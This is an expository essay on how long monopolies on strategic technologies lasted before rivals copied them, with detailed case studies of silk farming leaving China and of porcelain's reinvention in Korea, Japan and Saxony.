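# How long monopolies on strategic technologies lasted before rivals copied them

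## What counts as a monopoly and how to time it

Many of the technologies that states have competed over began in one place and stayed there for a while. Silk farming, porcelain and gunpowder began in China. Venice made glass that the rest of Europe could only buy. The United States built the first atomic bombs and the first stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect. A Dutch company, ASML, developed the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The time that outsiders needed to make what they wanted for themselves seems to vary enormously. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about four years, while China made porcelain for centuries before Europe could.

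Those two figures measure different things, so as they stand they do not show that modern secrets leak faster than old ones. The four years run from one explosion to another and cover a single rival that was trying in earnest. The centuries run from a gradual beginning in Chinese kilns to the first success in Europe, and they leave out China's neighbours. A fair comparison needs the same kinds of starting and ending events for both, and a clear definition of whose success ends a monopoly.

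Military planners have a practical reason to ask how long a technological lead could reasonably last. When Brow (2017) took up the question in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, the Pentagon was planning to spend at least $18 billion over five years on technologies meant to restore its lead over other powers.

The answer matters even more for replicators, which are machines that can build working copies of themselves from raw materials and energy. A four-year lead in ordinary weapons gives the leader four years of factory output, but if the leader's stock keeps doubling, each doubling adds as many machines as the leader already had. RAND, the American research institute, makes a related argument that an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work people do) becomes lasting dominance if reinvestment keeps widening the gap, and is otherwise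 temporary.

### Monopolies, rivals and copies

A state, city or company has a monopoly on a technology for as long as it can make the technology and no rival can. The monopoly holds even if rivals can get the product. Philip II of Spain owned some 2,000 pieces of Chinese porcelain, but this did not weaken China's monopoly on making it.

A rival is any party, enemy or not, that wants the technology and has some prospect of making it. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep its knowledge from "all other nations", according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. Wellerstein thinks these surely included Britain, whose scientists were working on the project at the time.

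Every duration therefore needs to be given relative to a named rival. Brow points out that a lead over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to gain, and lasts longer, than a lead over a power with similar laboratories and factories. China's porcelain monopoly lasted a different length of time against its Asian neighbours than against Europe, and the familiar "centuries" refer to Europe.

A monopoly also differs from a military advantage. Brow dates the American advantage in stealth from the mid-1980s to 2002. He chose 2002 because a Washington think tank then published its first papers on the layered defences with which China and Russia meant to keep American forces at a distance, not because of any foreign stealth aircraft. That is a reasonable way to time how long a weapon remained decisive, but a country may well remain the only one able to build a weapon after it stops being decisive.

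Rivals can end a monopoly by copying or by independent invention. Copying means gaining the technology with help from the leader's people, products, documents or stock (such as a breeding animal or a seed), while independent invention means gaining it without any of these. The line between them is blurred in practice, and European porcelain is a borderline case. Potts (2012), in *Technological Transfer and Innovation in Ancient Eurasia*, recounts the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 1940 description of it. Europeans had the finished bowls and knew that somebody could make them, but they had to find their own clay and design their own kilns. Kroeber considered the result an original invention that was nevertheless "not really independent", and he called the process stimulus diffusion. Under the definition above it counts as copying, but only barely, because Europeans were trying to reproduce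 the leader's product.

For older technologies, there may be no way to tell whether a rival copied them or invented them independently. Historians of metallurgy have argued for decades over whether Chinese bronze-working owed anything to the West. Cyril Stanley Smith would not assume independent invention just because no trace of contact survived, since he thought truly new inventions were hard and travellers could easily carry garbled information. Donald Wagner replied that whoever claims a transfer has to produce evidence of it. Potts shows that later finds from Xinjiang, in the far west of China, favour contact, at least for that region. Without such finds, the date a rival succeeded is often more certain than how it did so.

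### Two clocks

The first-success interval runs from the leader's first working example to the rival's. The service interval runs from the leader's first routine use or production to the rival's.

Suppose a country builds its first working engine in 1900 and starts producing engines routinely in 1910. Its neighbour builds a working engine in 1912 but cannot produce engines routinely until 1935. The first-success interval is 12 years and the service interval is 25. Mixing the milestones can distort the result, giving 2 years between the leader's first routine production and the neighbour's first engine, or 35 years between the leader's first engine and the neighbour's first routine production. A writer could make the same monopoly look short or long by choosing which dates to compare.

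The atomic bomb monopoly is unusually easy to date because an explosion leaves little doubt that the device works. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin called the American monopoly "a period bounded by explosions", running from Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The first-success interval begins three weeks earlier, with the American test in New Mexico on 16 July, but the difference is small over four years. Crafts are harder to date because potters and glassmakers improve their work gradually. A historian who counts a greyish, half-glassy pot as porcelain may date the start of a monopoly generations earlier than one who requires porcelain to be white and translucent.

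Neither interval measures how long the rival worked at the problem. In Gordin's account, the Soviet Union started on a bomb three times: in 1940, in 1943, and in earnest in 1945. Its effort therefore took nine, six or four years, depending on which start we count. American forecasters in the late 1940s did not know any of these dates, so even if they had correctly estimated that the job would take five years, they could not have worked out when it would be finished.

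### What "the secret" can mean

After the Second World War, American politicians spoke of "the atomic secret" as if it were one thing. Wellerstein (2008) recounts that scientists had disputed this since 1945, arguing that the bomb rested on facts of nature that scientists in any nation could discover. Much of the quarrel came from the word "secret", which can mean the knowledge that a thing is possible, the knowledge of how to make it, or the facilities, materials and skilled people needed to make it.

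The knowledge that a technology is possible usually gets out first, because any sale or public use reveals it. According to Gordin's talk at the Carnegie Council, people inside the American project were unsure until about 1943 whether a bomb could work at all. Hiroshima showed everyone that it could, just as exported bowls showed European potters that porcelain could be made. Stealth was an exception, because for years its makers could hide even the fact that it was possible. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft shrinks only with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar reflection, so halving that distance requires cutting the reflection sixteenfold. In the 1970s most engineers thought this was not worth attempting. Brow quotes Alan Brown, a designer at Lockheed, which built the first stealth prototypes, as saying that secrecy served partly to deny an adversary "the knowledge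 that a problem has been solved".

Some of the knowledge needed to make a technology can be written down in drawings, formulas and reports, which a spy can photograph and a government can publish. Days after Hiroshima, the American government published a good deal of this kind of knowledge about the atomic bomb in an official history called the Smyth Report. According to Gordin, information could be included if a well-equipped laboratory could have worked it out within one to two years. This was a sensible test because it graded a secret by how much time it would save a rival.

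The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The term comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, describes it as knowledge passed on through shared hands-on experience. Dennis's clearest example, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had worked with him.

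It is harder to establish how much this protects a weapon. Dennis notes that the Soviet Union had stolen plans but still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took, and he concludes that Soviet engineers had to reinvent American skills. But they also had to build an entire nuclear industry, and Gordin considers uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project, so missing skill alone cannot explain the four years. The United States provided a cleaner test in 1952, when it set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Livermore had uranium and money, and its designers received all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, where the first bombs had been designed. Their first two nuclear tests failed, and one did not even knock down the tower that held the device. But Livermore was also trying out unfamiliar materials and designs, which Dennis counts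 as part of the trouble, so even this case overstates how much inexperience would hinder a team that only wanted to copy. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme and makes it more expensive, but probably does not stop it.

Such skill does not protect a monopoly forever. When biologists began to use the polymerase chain reaction, a method of multiplying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does the job. Once toolmakers have built a skill into equipment, a rival can buy the equipment instead of learning the skill, unless the toolmaker has a monopoly of its own. The leader can also lose the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in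 a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them.

That leaves plant, materials and people. President Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Churchill told the House of Commons that November that the Americans should keep to themselves the production methods they had developed at enormous expense and on a gigantic scale. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946, proposed to control uranium and let the knowledge spread. Wellerstein considers the logic sound, because thousands of tons of ore are harder to hide or send than facts. Congress instead put the legal weight on guarding knowledge in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Shapin explains. A state that protects documents while its rival is short of ore may credit its secrecy with a delay that the shortage caused.

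### Why the record misleads

Anyone forecasting the end of a monopoly would like to have a base rate, which is how often, or after how long, something has happened in comparable past cases. The Americans who tried to predict a Soviet bomb had, by Gordin's count at the Carnegie Council, two data points: the United States had built a bomb in three and a half years, and Germany had never built one. Their predictions ranged from two years to never.

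A longer list of cases helps only if it is a fair sample, and a list of famous secrets is not. People remember silk and porcelain partly because those monopolies lasted so long. A dye recipe that a neighbouring town copied within a season was forgotten and probably left no document, so a list compiled from memory will make monopolies look more durable than they usually were. Careful researchers also pick cases for their longevity. Brow, who studied radar, the atomic bomb and stealth, says he found stealth compelling "primarily due to its longevity as an advantage". That is a good reason to study a case, but including cases chosen this way in an average will bias it upward.

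Monopolies that have not yet ended introduce a different error. One that began ten years ago and still stands has lasted at least ten years, but its final length is unknown. Leaving out such cases tends to discard the most durable monopolies, and entering this one at ten years treats it as if it ended today. Either choice makes monopolies look shorter than they are. This error runs in the opposite direction from the one that fame introduces, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

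The distortion that is hardest to detect occurs when a monopoly lasts because rivals aren't trying to copy the technology. For decades after the Apollo landings, only the United States had put people on the Moon, but for most of that time no other state was seriously trying to. Stealth is a somewhat similar case. Brow writes that in the technology's early years the Soviet Union stayed committed to its air-defence network and nuclear arsenal. The length of such a monopoly reflects the rival's priorities as well as how well the leader protects its technology.

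The forecasters' two data points had the same fault. Germany decided not to mount a Manhattan Project at roughly the time of Roosevelt's first approval in October 1941, and Dennis remarks that only one party was running in the supposed race for the bomb. Germany's data point, "never", therefore reflected that decision and gave very little information about how hard a bomb was to build. That left the forecasters with one figure, the three and a half years of the American programme. The Soviet Union took four years once it began in earnest.

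## How silk farming left China

The length of China's silk monopoly depends on what counts as silk farming, when it began and which rival is meant. Popular histories often put it at about three thousand years, far longer than any modern state has kept a weapon to itself.

### What a rival had to copy

Most silk comes from the cocoons of one domesticated moth, *Bombyx mori*, whose caterpillars eat mulberry leaves. Silk farming, or sericulture, means growing the mulberries, hatching and feeding the caterpillars, and turning their cocoons into thread. Workers make the best thread by reeling, or winding the long filament off the cocoon in one piece. To do this, they have to kill the chrysalis, usually in boiling water, before it becomes a moth and breaks out. A pierced cocoon yields only short fibres, which have to be spun like wool and make a rougher, less even thread.

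*The Silk Cycle in China and its Migration* (Zanier, 2020) explains that silkworm eggs must hatch just as the mulberry buds open, and that once the keeper has warmed them, nothing can stop the hatching. Worms that hatch too early starve. The worms need fresh leaves, which can be carried only a few miles, and until the nineteenth century cocoons were rarely still fit for reeling after a long journey. Finished thread could be carried thousands of miles, so foreign weavers could build an industry on Chinese thread without knowing how to raise silkworms.

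Other moths make usable silk, and people in South Asia seem to have used silk from local species very early. In *New Evidence for Early Silk in the Indus Civilization*, Good, Kenoyer and Meadow (2009) examined thread preserved inside ornaments from Harappa and Chanhu-daro, two cities in what is now Pakistan. Under an electron microscope, the Harappan fibres, from about 2450 and 2200 BCE, resembled the silk of two wild moths native to South Asia. The Chanhu-daro thread appeared to be reeled, which would mean that reeling was not exclusively Chinese either.

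However, the identification of the Indian finds rests on the shape of badly decayed fibres. Lee, Pires and colleagues developed a protein test because it had proved so hard to tell which species a silk came from (*Species identification of silks by protein mass spectrometry*, 2022). Even if the identification is correct, the Indian fibres are a substitute for Chinese silk, so they weaken the claim that only China had silk but do not show that anyone else could farm the mulberry silkworm.

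### When the monopoly began

The oldest trace of silk comes from Jiahu, a Stone Age village in central China. In *Biomolecular Evidence of Silk from 8,500 Years Ago* (2016), Gong, Li and colleagues tested soil from beneath the pelvises of skeletons in three tombs, where remains of clothing were most likely to survive. They found fragments of fibroin, the main protein in silk, in two of the tombs, but none in the third or in soil from nearby. This is fairly good evidence that people at Jiahu had silk, but it doesn't show whether they farmed silkworms or gathered wild cocoons.

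Zanier dates the start of silk farming to around 4000 BCE or earlier. He cites stone and clay models of silkworms from between 4100 and 3400 BCE, a fragment of *Bombyx mori* cloth from about 3600 BCE, and a second fragment from about 2750 BCE. Good and her colleagues still treated the site of the later cloth as the earliest evidence. The two fragments give starting dates for the monopoly about 850 years apart. Both dates may be too late, since farming could have begun well before the oldest surviving cloth was made.

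### The first transfers

*Silkworm cultivation predating the Silk Road in southern Central Asia (2000 BCE)* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes three dried cocoons from Sapalli Tepe, a Bronze Age fortress in southern Uzbekistan. The team radiocarbon-dated one to between 1940 and 1765 BCE. Until recently, historians thought that silk farming left China only in the last few centuries BCE. Two of the cocoons still contained silk proteins, which the team matched to the domesticated moth. Charcoal from the fortress and two nearby sites included mulberry, a tree that probably did not grow wild in the region.

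The cocoons and the charcoal are good evidence that people there raised mulberry silkworms. But the cocoons are as small as those of the moth's wild ancestor, and the team acknowledges that it has only one data point. Central Asians may also have learned to farm silk and then lost the skill, in which case China regained its monopoly over them. In *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, the historian Wu found no convincing evidence of silk farming in the sixth century CE in Sogdiana, the region around Samarkand, a little farther north. A mural there from the mid-seventh century shows Chinese envoys bringing the king strings of cocoons, which would be an odd gift if his own subjects were producing them.

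There is little evidence about how silk farming spread to Korea and Japan. Zanier writes that it began to leave China a few centuries before the Common Era and went east first. He doesn't describe how this happened, but he explains why it would have been easy. Korea and Japan have wet summers, so farmers there can grow mulberries as low bushes and pick the leaves soon after planting. In the dry summers of inner Asia and the Mediterranean, mulberries do better as full trees with deep roots. Farmers have to wait six to eight years before they can safely pick all of a tree's leaves, and the tree takes another twenty years to reach full growth.

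The most famous story is about Khotan, an oasis kingdom in what is now western China. Xuanzang, a seventh-century Chinese Buddhist pilgrim, recorded that Khotan's king wanted silkworms, but the ruler who had them would not share. The king then asked to marry a princess and told her to bring her own silkworms if she wanted silk robes. She hid mulberry seeds and silkworm eggs in the lining of her headdress. In *Ancient Khotan*, the archaeologist Aurel Stein describes a painted panel from a local shrine on which an attendant points to the princess's headdress.

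The panel dates from the eighth century, so it shows only that people believed the story. The evidence for silk farming itself is much better. Stein found mulberry trunks at Niya, a settlement abandoned in the third century CE, and other archaeologists have found pierced cocoons from before the fourth century. Wu places the transfer between the second century BCE and the third century CE.

The Khotanese copied only part of the Chinese process. They let the moths escape from the cocoons and spun the broken fibres. According to Xuanzang, the new queen had forbidden anyone to kill silkworms. Wu suggests that the Khotanese either were influenced by Buddhism or did not know the Chinese method. China had lost its monopoly on the silkworm to Khotan but could still make better thread.

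### The eggs that reached Byzantium

Byzantium, the eastern half of the Roman Empire, bought much of its raw silk through Persia, its enemy. Historians usually date the arrival of silkworms in Byzantium to about 552, in the reign of the emperor Justinian. The evidence is two short accounts. In one, translated as *The Roman Silk Industry*, Procopius, who lived at the time, writes that monks came from India and told Justinian they had learned to make silk in a country called Serinda. They said live worms would not survive the journey but eggs would. Justinian promised them a reward, and they went back for the eggs, hatched them in the warmth of dung and fed the worms on mulberry leaves.

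Theophanes of Byzantium, writing later in the century, says that one Persian, rather than several monks, brought the eggs from the country of the Seres, the silk people. The man carried them in a walking stick, according to the translation in *Cathay and the Way Thither*, or in the hollow stem of a plant, according to Wu's translation. Procopius, whose account has the monks, mentions no container. The familiar picture of monks with hollow canes therefore combines two accounts that disagree about who brought the eggs.

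Later writers added details to the story. Vasilief, in *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, has the smugglers evading "the watchfulness of the Chinese inspectors", who appear in neither account. The smugglers may never have been in China. Wu argues that the eggs came from Khotan or nearby, because Theophanes writes that the worms "grew wings". This suggests that the keeper let the moths emerge, as the Khotanese did. The argument is plausible but not decisive, since every silk farmer has to let some moths emerge to lay the next year's eggs. Wu has a stronger case against the other candidates, because there is no good evidence that most of them had mulberry silkworms at that date.

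The monks also told Justinian that the eggs of a single hatching were innumerable. Unlike smuggled silk, smuggled silkworms multiply, so a hundred of them can supply a whole industry. Suppose each pair of moths leaves a hundred offspring that survive to breed, with one generation a year. A hundred moths become 5,000 after one year, 250,000 after two and 12.5 million after three. A thief therefore needs to succeed only once, as was also true of the rubber and cinchona seeds that Europeans later took from South America.

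Mulberry trees could not multiply nearly as fast as silkworms. Within a few years the worms would have eaten every leaf within reach, and new trees took decades to grow. Farmers also believed that imported silkworms degenerated and that they had to keep buying fresh eggs from the place of origin. In the tenth century, farmers near the Caspian Sea still sent for eggs from Merv, an oasis in what is now Turkmenistan. Modern scientists doubt that the worms really degenerated, but the belief itself kept some copiers dependent on their suppliers.

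Byzantium kept importing raw silk until at least the tenth century, some 400 years after the eggs arrived. Wu finds no solid evidence of silk farming in the empire before the eleventh century. Zanier believes the story of the eggs but concludes that the venture either failed or produced only small amounts of poor silk. One likely cause is that the trees grew slowly. Another, according to Wu, is that Byzantine farmers had inherited the Khotanese method and could not reel their cocoons. Weavers of luxury cloth would then have preferred imported reeled silk, which would explain why a study of patterned silks from about 600 to 1300 found so little spun thread.

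The evidence for silk farming in Persia is later than the Byzantine story, even though Persia was much closer to China. Merv had a flourishing silk industry by the late ninth century, and silkworms spread from there to the southern shore of the Caspian. Chinese craftsmen may have helped. Du Huan, a Chinese man captured by Arab forces at the Battle of Talas in 751, met two Chinese silk weavers in the Islamic empire, though how they got there is unclear.

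In 1147 Roger II, the Norman king of Sicily, sent a fleet against Byzantine Greece, and it carried off silk workers from Thebes and Corinth to Palermo. Southern Italy already had silk farming by then. By the early eleventh century, the bishop of Reggio in Calabria was collecting a fee from people who picked mulberry leaves on his land, and letters of medieval Jewish merchants suggest that Sicily produced some raw silk even earlier. Roger gained skilled workers, whom Zanier considers as necessary as silkworm eggs and mulberry trees. His best example comes from around 1720, when the British obtained plans for the silk-twisting machines of Piedmont, in northern Italy, and built giant copies at Derby. Zanier judges that the experiment failed miserably because the British had not imported the workers or the earlier stages of production.

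### Did China execute silkworm smugglers?

The early accounts of the silkworm thefts do not support the claim, found in many retellings, that China punished the export of silkworms with death. Procopius and Theophanes mention no Chinese law. Xuanzang's story comes closest. In Stein's version, reproduced by the Digital Silk Road Project, a Japanese online archive, the ruler "strictly prohibited" anyone from taking mulberry seeds or silkworm eggs across the frontier, but there is no mention of execution.

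Even the ban may not have been Chinese. Stein calls the ruler Chinese, but Xuanzang wrote only of an "eastern kingdom", which scholars have identified as either China or Loulan, another oasis state. The only punishment that Wu reports from Xuanzang barred Khotanese who killed silkworms from silk farming for several years. These stories are not evidence of a Chinese death penalty for smugglers, though an old Chinese law code might still contain one.

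The Chinese also put the method in writing. In about 540, shortly before the eggs reached Constantinople, Jia Sixie completed an agricultural encyclopedia that covered mulberry growing and silkworm rearing in detail, including two ways of killing the chrysalis. A foreigner who could read it would still have needed silkworm eggs, mulberry trees and practice.

### How long the monopoly lasted

The table below gives the time from each piece of early Chinese cloth to the first evidence, or the traditional date, of the rival having mulberry silkworms. These are rough first-success intervals, because neither endpoint is strictly the date of a first success.

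| Rival | Silk farming there | Years from 3600 BCE | Years from 2750 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Uzbekistan | 1940–1765 BCE, one site | 1,660–1,835 | 810–985 |
| Korea and Japan | a few centuries BCE, poorly documented | about 3,300 | about 2,450 |
| Khotan | between 200 BCE and 300 CE | 3,400–3,900 | 2,550–3,050 |
| Byzantium | about 552 CE | about 4,150 | about 3,300 |
| Persia and Merv | by the late ninth century CE | about 4,500 | about 3,600 |

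With the later starting date, the figure of "three thousand years" is right for Byzantium and Persia and just possibly for Khotan, but not for Korea and Japan. With the earlier date, it is more than a thousand years too short for Byzantium. If the Uzbek cocoons are what they appear to be, the first monopoly lasted less than two thousand years with either starting date, and the people who ended it lived farther from China's silk regions than the Khotanese did.

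All these figures include long periods when the eventual copier was not a rival. Chinese histories, probably drawing on what the envoy Gan Ying heard in 97 CE, describe the people of the Roman Empire as anxious to obtain Chinese silk. Justinian obtained silkworm eggs about 455 years later, but for much of that time the Romans seem to have wanted a cheaper supplier rather than silkworms of their own. Zanier notes that Justinian's court had already tried to bypass the Persian middlemen by sea, with Ethiopian help. The monks who then offered to fetch the eggs did so in one return journey.

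Nobody can date the start of routine silk production in China, so the gap between routine production there and in rival states cannot be calculated. The Byzantines took about as long to go from their first silkworm eggs to a documented industry as the Romans had taken to obtain the eggs after first wanting silk.

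## How porcelain was copied in Asia and Europe

A porcelain bowl, unlike a smuggled silkworm, could not be used to start an industry. Chinese porcelain reached Europe in the fourteenth century, but Europeans collected and imitated it for more than three hundred years before they made the real thing in Saxony, in eastern Germany, in about 1708. Saxony's ruler tried to keep the method to himself, but Vienna acquired it about ten years later.

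### What a buyer could not see

Western writers usually reserve the word "porcelain" for pottery that is white, lets light through and rings when struck. According to Smarthistory, an art history site, potters fire it at about 1,300 °C, a little hotter than stoneware, which is tough but opaque. Collectors call the Chinese kind hard-paste porcelain to distinguish it from the softer European imitations.

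Potters at Jingdezhen, the city in southern China that supplied the emperors, made porcelain mainly from kaolin and petuntse. Kaolin is a white clay that barely softens even in a very hot kiln. Petuntse, or porcelain stone, is a crushed rock containing feldspar, which melts into glass. In the kiln, the petuntse melts around the kaolin, which holds the pot in shape. The fired pot contains crystals, which make it strong, and glass, which makes it translucent (Heimann 2025, *The German Polymath Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus*). The pot stays opaque if it has too little glass and sags if it has too much.

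Imitators could learn almost none of this from a finished bowl. Firing had turned both ingredients into something new, and nobody could tell from the bowl how hot the kiln had been. The material was shiny and translucent and looked like white glass, so many European imitators mixed glass into their clay.

Having one of the ingredients did not help much either. *The First Letter from Père d'Entrecolles*, written by the French Jesuit in 1712, recounts a story he heard from a rich merchant at Jingdezhen. Some Europeans had bought petuntse and taken it home to make porcelain, but they failed because they had not taken any kaolin. The merchant laughed that they had wanted "a body in which the flesh would be supported without bones".

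Even Jingdezhen's own potters could fail when they moved. D'Entrecolles reports that some took their materials to Fujian to be nearer to European customers, but had no success. The Kangxi emperor brought others to Beijing with everything they used in their work, and they failed too, though d'Entrecolles thought politics might have played a part. His sources were people in Jingdezhen, who may have liked to believe that only their city could make porcelain. But if the stories are even roughly true, skilled workers and the right materials were sometimes not enough. Perhaps the potters depended on kilns and fuel they could not take with them.

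### Which pots count as porcelain

Chinese potters were making hard, glazed, high-fired pottery by the Shang dynasty, which began in about 1600 BCE. Archaeologists call this pottery proto-porcelain, and *The Earliest Chinese Proto-Porcelain Excavated from Kiln Sites* describes evidence that it may be older. By about 200 CE, the best of it had developed into what Chinese writers count as porcelain.

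Western writers usually give a later date, partly because they sort pottery differently. Neumann's *White Ware in Northern China* points out that Chinese has two main categories, low-fired and high-fired. English has three: earthenware, stoneware and porcelain. Translators often use "porcelain" for the whole Chinese high-fired category, so a green-glazed pot that a Western museum would label stoneware can appear in a Chinese history as porcelain.

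By the Western definition, porcelain began in northern China in about 600. *Researchers explore raw materials and firing technology for porcelain from late sixth-century Xing kiln* (Zhang, 2024) describes a study of some of the earliest candidates. Lu Xiaoke and his team at the Shanghai Institute of Ceramics analysed white pots and green ones (celadon) from the Xing kilns in Hebei province, and found that the potters had deliberately chosen a purer raw material for the white pots. The potters also fired the white pots slightly cooler than the celadon, at an average of 1,242 °C rather than 1,279 °C, which kept the glaze from building up and made the pots whiter.

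Those averages are a little below the usual temperature for porcelain, and museums are unsure what to call such pots. The Minneapolis Institute of Art describes white wares of this period as "arguably the world's earliest porcelains" in *White porcelaneous stoneware with white glaze*, although the entry's title calls the bottle stoneware. In *Xing ware Porcelaneous stoneware with clear glaze*, the museum dates the best Xing ware, fired at about 1,320 °C, to the eighth and ninth centuries. A historian using a strict definition of porcelain could therefore start the monopoly about two centuries later.

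D'Entrecolles looked for the origin of porcelain in the annals of the district around Jingdezhen, which record that local potters were already supplying the emperor in the second year of the first Tang emperor's reign. That year was 619, since the Tang dynasty began in 618, but d'Entrecolles placed it in the fifth century. The correct date fits a start in about 600, although the record doesn't show what kind of pottery the emperor was getting.

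The same definition of porcelain must apply to China and its rivals. By the broad Chinese definition, which includes high-fired stoneware, China had porcelain by about 200 CE. Europe had it once German potters were making such stoneware, between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries, roughly 1,000 to 1,300 years later. By the Western definition, China had porcelain by about 600 and Europe had it in 1708, about 1,100 years later, so the two definitions give similar intervals. Taking the start date from the Chinese definition and the end date from the Western one would overstate the monopoly at 1,500 years.

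### Korea and Japan

According to Smarthistory, Korean potters imitated Chinese porcelain with considerable success up to the fourteenth century. Historians often date Korea's own porcelain to that century. Korea therefore began making porcelain at most 700 to 800 years after China did, or sooner if some of the earlier imitations count as porcelain.

Japan took longer, although its elite had been importing Chinese porcelain from early on. Japanese armies invaded Korea between 1592 and 1598 and brought back captive potters. The Koreans knew how to build better kilns, and one of them recognised porcelain clay near Arita, in southwestern Japan. Several kilns were soon working there. Japan had had this clay all the time it was importing porcelain, so recognising the clay mattered as much as knowing how to fire it.

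From about 1660, Chinese and Dutch merchants shipped Japanese porcelain to Europe, where it replaced Chinese exports that civil war had disrupted. Japan had built a large export industry within about sixty years of capturing Korean potters. It did not need to get the method from China, because Korea already had it and was much easier to raid.

### Europe's imitations

The earliest Chinese porcelain known in Europe is a vase, now in Dublin, which probably arrived in 1338 as a gift to the pope. According to The Frick Collection, a New York museum, porcelain began to arrive regularly only in the mid-sixteenth century, after Portuguese ships had reached southern China. Few European potters are likely to have handled any before then, so Europe was hardly a rival for most of the Chinese monopoly.

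The first serious European attempt was in Florence, where the ruling Medici family sponsored a workshop from 1575 to 1587. It made soft-paste porcelain, a mixture of clay and glassy materials that melts at a lower temperature than the Chinese kind. Soft paste could be translucent, but it was not as hard as Chinese porcelain and tended to slump in the kiln. French factories revived it in the late seventeenth century. Potters at Delft, in the Netherlands, covered earthenware with a white tin glaze and painted it in blue. Delftware looked Chinese from across a room, but it was still opaque earthenware under the glaze.

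German potters may have been closer to making porcelain without knowing it. Heimann regards medieval German stoneware as a forerunner of porcelain because it had a similar chemical composition. The potters could already fire clay at high temperatures, but they needed a whiter clay and something that would melt around it.

### Tschirnhaus and Böttger

Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a Saxon nobleman and mathematician, came to porcelain by studying heat. He built large lenses that focused sunlight on a small spot, perhaps reaching 2,000 °C, and used them to test minerals at temperatures ordinary furnaces could not reach. White clay from Colditz, in Saxony, would not melt even under the lens. But when he added a little alabaster, limestone or chalk, he got a dense, hard, translucent material. In February 1694 he wrote to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz that his experiments had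 given him the idea of making porcelain. Three years later he published the principle behind it, that two materials that hardly melt by themselves, such as flint and chalk, can melt easily together.

Tschirnhaus had also learned the rival method, soft-paste porcelain, in France, according to American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry*. In 1701 he bought some pieces from the factory at Saint-Cloud, near Paris, but they soon cracked on their own, which he blamed on the salts in the mixture. His own recipe needed no salts, but a lens could heat only a small spot, and he feared that the glassmakers' furnaces would be too weak to fire a whole pot. Money troubles then kept him from the work for years. By 1699 potters and glassmakers in Dresden, the Saxon capital, were firing small white vessels for him, but he gave up again, perhaps because he didn't know how to glaze them.

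Johann Friedrich Böttger was an apprentice pharmacist who had fled Berlin in 1701 after claiming that he could make gold. Augustus the Strong, ruler of Saxony and king of Poland, had him seized and ordered him to produce it. Tschirnhaus took charge of the prisoner in 1704. Böttger never made any gold, but his new furnaces, built to Tschirnhaus's specifications, became so hot that they cracked and melted his crucibles. In May 1706 Tschirnhaus, Böttger and a mining official named Gottfried Pabst von Ohain devised a tougher mixture for the crucibles. The mixture also made a handsome red stoneware, which they sold as cups at the Leipzig fair.

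The furnaces were now hot enough for porcelain too. A laboratory record of 15 January 1708 describes seven mixtures, four of which came out white and translucent. These four contained 87.5 to 90 per cent Colditz clay, and the rest was alabaster. In July, Pabst von Ohain sent the laboratory almost pure kaolin from a mine near Aue, in the Saxon mountains, and Tschirnhaus used it to make a small cup. Pabst von Ohain later gave the recipe as nine parts Colditz clay, nine parts kaolin and three parts alabaster.

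Tschirnhaus died that October, and his cup disappeared the same day. In March 1709 Böttger told the king that he had invented porcelain and could make it at will. Historians still disagree about which of them deserves the credit. The Metropolitan Museum of Art, in *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century*, credits Böttger and dates the discovery to 1709. Heimann credits Tschirnhaus and suspects that Böttger stole his papers, because a box of them was found among Böttger's belongings after Böttger died. But Heimann also mentions a rumour that a colleague had given Böttger the documents, which could also explain the box.

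*Böttger's eureka!* (Zumbulyadis 2010) credits both Böttger and Tschirnhaus, along with their assistants and kiln builders. This seems the fairest view, because the result depended on Tschirnhaus's experiments with heat, Pabst von Ohain's search for clay and years of work on furnaces. Crediting one man rather than the other changes the end date of the 1,100-year monopoly by only a year.

### How much the Saxons copied

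Heimann calls Saxon porcelain an independent development, although he agrees that its makers set out to imitate Asian porcelain. Marchand's *Porcelain*, a history of the industry in central Europe, calls their recipe "an approximation of the Chinese recipe". The recipe is the best evidence of independence, because the Saxons used alabaster where Jingdezhen used petuntse. They switched to a feldspar-bearing rock like petuntse only in about 1720, and anyone working from Chinese instructions would probably have looked for such a rock first.

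The Saxons seem to have had no help from Chinese workers, documents or raw materials, but they had Chinese bowls to compare their own pots with. Their porcelain therefore still counts as copying, though only of the kind Kroeber called stimulus diffusion.

Europe already had the secret of porcelain when d'Entrecolles described the Chinese process in his letters. He wrote the first in September 1712, two years after Augustus had founded his factory at Meissen, and did not know that anyone in Europe had succeeded. He had learned the process from Christian converts who worked in the potteries, from merchants and from Chinese books. In his second letter, of 1722, he added that another mineral, which he called *hoa-che*, could replace kaolin. The letters later became important to Sèvres, the French porcelain factory, and so helped Meissen's competitors catch up.

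### Meissen loses its secret

Augustus founded the factory in Dresden in 1710 and moved it later that year to the Albrechtsburg, a castle on a cliff above the town of Meissen. According to the Frick Collection, he moved it because he was determined to keep the formula secret. Böttger remained a prisoner until 1714, and even then he could not leave Saxony. VisualArtsDB's *Cup and Saucer* notes that the authorities also made it difficult for other workers to leave. Venice had long tried to control its glassmakers in much the same way.

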